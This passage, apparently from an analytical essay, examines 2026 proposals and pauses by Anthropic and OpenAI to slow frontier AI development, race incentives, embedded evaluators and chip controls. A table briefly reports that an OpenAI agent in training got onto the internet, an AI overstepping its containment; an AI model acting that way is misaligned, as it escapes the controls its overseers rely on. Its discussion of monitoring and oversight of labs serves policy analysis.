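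By November 30, when Amodei published the second part of his essay, he had moved from asking for coordination to outlining a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI (the waiting period of 60 to 90 days), and a broader provision for pacing. The fifth element would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the federal law, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

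Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the labs would agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

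Anthropic's waiting period limits how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's proposed ceiling limits how capable it can become. In theory, a ceiling makes cheating less tempting by reducing the prize for getting ahead. If an enforced ceiling cut the prize in the earlier example from 500 to 100, a developer would need a 78% chance of a decisive lead, rather than 7%, to be tempted to cheat. But a company that broke the ceiling undetected would still win the full prize. The ceiling would also be hard to define, since a model can far exceed people at mathematics and still lag behind them at other work.

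### The pauses and delays

OpenAI and Anthropic also announced some restraints of their own:

| Developer | What it held back | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Development of its models | Over by September 20 | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Slowed work on its newest model, Astra | Unknown | Cybersecurity risks |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had fixed and tested its controls | An agent in training got onto the internet |
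| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Stronger security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | To slow recursive self-improvement |

The public evidence for all five consists of the companies' own statements. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming in September and decided whether it had met them. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it had to confirm that it had closed the security gap and finish further tests in which people try to make the system misbehave. Condon reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared.

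Anthropic gave more detail about how it would use its delay. It had moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay. The newspaper also reports that Anthropic had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones. The release pause must have been short or selective, because Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

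*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months and the rival did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, and the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead that size.

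The 14-day wait would slow developers much less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

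In September Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, even the 60-day version would give him only about a third of a year. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of models would separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Both estimates depend on guesses about how AI research will speed up, but in both the waits would add months at most. A wait could still be useful if evaluators spent it looking for problems in the new model.

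### Whether progress slowed

Developers kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month, although it had paused work on its most capable models in late September.

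These dates are weak evidence of the pace of research. A model released in November may have finished its main training before September, in which case a slowdown that began in September would affect models released in 2027. A company can also release several modest models while holding back a strong one, or release nothing while it trains at full speed. OpenAI's November release could mean that its pause was short, that it had already trained the new models, or that the pause did not cover them.

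The other evidence comes from pretraining. In November OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss on the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest that the decline should have slowed instead.

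METR's result is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up during 2026, but most of the period it covers came before the September statements. It also can't show how fast OpenAI would have gone without its pauses. If a developer improved at seven times its old rate but stopped completely for six weeks of the year, it would still average about 6.2 times the old rate for that year. An outsider would see a large acceleration even though the company had held back.

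METR's evaluation of Anthropic found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic would therefore have to slow down by about half to return to the pace it would have without that help, whereas losing six weeks in a year cuts progress by only about 12%.

To find out whether a company held back, evaluators would need to compare its actual training runs with the plans it made before September. They could also check whether it moved computing power from research to customers, but outsiders can't see the information needed for either check.

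### What an agreement would have needed

These pauses had no common trigger. OpenAI stopped after failures in its own systems, and Anthropic decides for itself which of its models advance the frontier and so require a 14-day wait. In September Amodei had urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That resembles the scheme in which one model's failed test makes all developers stop similar work. But nothing obliged OpenAI's rivals to pause when it did in September, and Anthropic said its own later delay was not a response to any incident.

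Developers made the most progress on monitoring. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Their access should shorten the detection lag, because an evaluator inside the company can learn of a training run long before it produces a model that customers see. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, invited evaluators depend on the company's consent unless the law guarantees their access. Embedded evaluators are also much less useful for coordination if only some developers admit them, because those developers can't tell whether the others are keeping their promises.

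No company offered to accept a penalty for racing or threatened to penalize a rival for it. Amodei relies instead on what he calls a race to the top, in which companies copy the good practices that help their competitors recruit. He says that when candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies soon become more interested in that practice.

This approach probably works for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety report. It is less likely to work for a slowdown, because researchers and customers are also attracted to the company with the best model. Amodei concedes that the approach works better for a leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that slowed down enough to lose its lead would have less influence over the others.

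Developers outside the joint effort remain free to expand. Meta was not among the four developers whose leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, though several of its senior researchers had signed the July statement. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights in November, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the same month. In response to Chinese competition, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips out of China while the two governments try to cooperate. Mowshowitz wants Congress to pass three chip bills. Successful controls would force Chinese developers to slow down, but American developers could lose their lead by slowing down if the controls fail.

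### What the suppliers did

Two of the leaders who endorsed Amodei's call run businesses whose parent companies supply Anthropic with computing power. Musk's SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic, and Google is one of its largest cloud providers. The two leaders could have supported the call by offering to limit the supply of computing power to any developer that raced, including their own, but neither did so in their public replies.

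SpaceX kept adding capacity under its enlarged lease with Anthropic after Musk's endorsement, with the last of it due three months later, in December. This does not prove that Musk was insincere, because Anthropic can use the processors to serve customers and test safety measures, and a developer can slow down training without having fewer chips. But extra processors also make a secret training run easier, so a supplier that wanted to enforce a slowdown would need some control over how its customers used them.

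Nvidia's Jensen Huang spent the year on the opposite side from Amodei on both China and open-source AI, according to Parekh. He was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, after private briefings with two House committees. His position fits Nvidia's commercial interest, since tighter export controls would reduce its sales. Amodei has asked for chips to be kept from China but not for them to be rationed among American developers, so Huang has not had to say whether Nvidia would enforce a domestic limit. Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian buyers and halted some shipments in 2026, but it did so because of export controls.

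The developers' plans gave suppliers little to do. Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government in September to test frontier models and block unsafe ones, as Berkowitz reported. That would make a regulator responsible for enforcement. Neither Amodei's three steps nor his five principles include having chip makers or cloud companies cut off a developer that breaks a limit. Rivals might not have trusted Google and SpaceX with that power anyway, since both companies train their own models.

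### Restraint, repairs or the protection of a lead

One explanation for the announcements is that the companies were sincerely worried and did what they felt able to do alone. A reader of StanislavKrym's post argues for this view. Suppose Anthropic believes that powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%, while a joint slowdown might raise it above 80%. A company with these beliefs would campaign for a joint slowdown, take small steps by itself and refuse to stop alone, much as Anthropic has done.

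Every developer can make this argument, which is its weakness. If OpenAI also believes it is the safest company, each has a reason to race against the other, even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. Developers can therefore follow this reasoning sincerely and still act unsafely.

Anthropic's delay appeared to do the company some harm. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety hurts them competitively. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after it listed on the stock market and raised $81 billion. Yet its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, so investors either did not expect the delay to hurt the company much or were reacting to something else.

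Ordinary incident response explains OpenAI's behaviour at least as well. Any company would stop a training run whose safeguards had just failed, even if its rivals did not slow down, and would resume once it had fixed the fault, which is the condition OpenAI set in September. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei denied that any incident caused the delay. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and moved its staff and computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. A third replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a pretence. METR's evaluators could also settle the question if Anthropic let them publish its original planned start date.

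Others think the companies wanted to protect their position. In September, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the June essay came days after Anthropic reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Amodei was open about his interest in keeping a lead, writing that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

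This explanation accounts well for requests that would burden competitors, such as tighter chip controls and testing requirements that small companies would struggle to afford. It explains the delay in pretraining less well, because a company that slows down alone reduces its own lead. A leader that fears an accident has both safety and commercial reasons to want its rivals to slow down, and the theory suggests that a developer with a large lead is most able to slow down first.

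Commercial pressure works against slowing down. In the essay *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a supporter of the July statement worries that the two leading companies are driven by competition and the need to pay off debts. Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers continue whether or not it trains a new model, so its delay becomes harder to sustain if revenue falls.

Anthropic's decision in January could help distinguish these explanations. If it started pretraining on schedule, all of them would remain plausible. If it extended the delay while Google and OpenAI were training, it would give up more of its lead with no promise of a return. Neither a routine pause between models nor a plan to protect its position would easily explain that choice.
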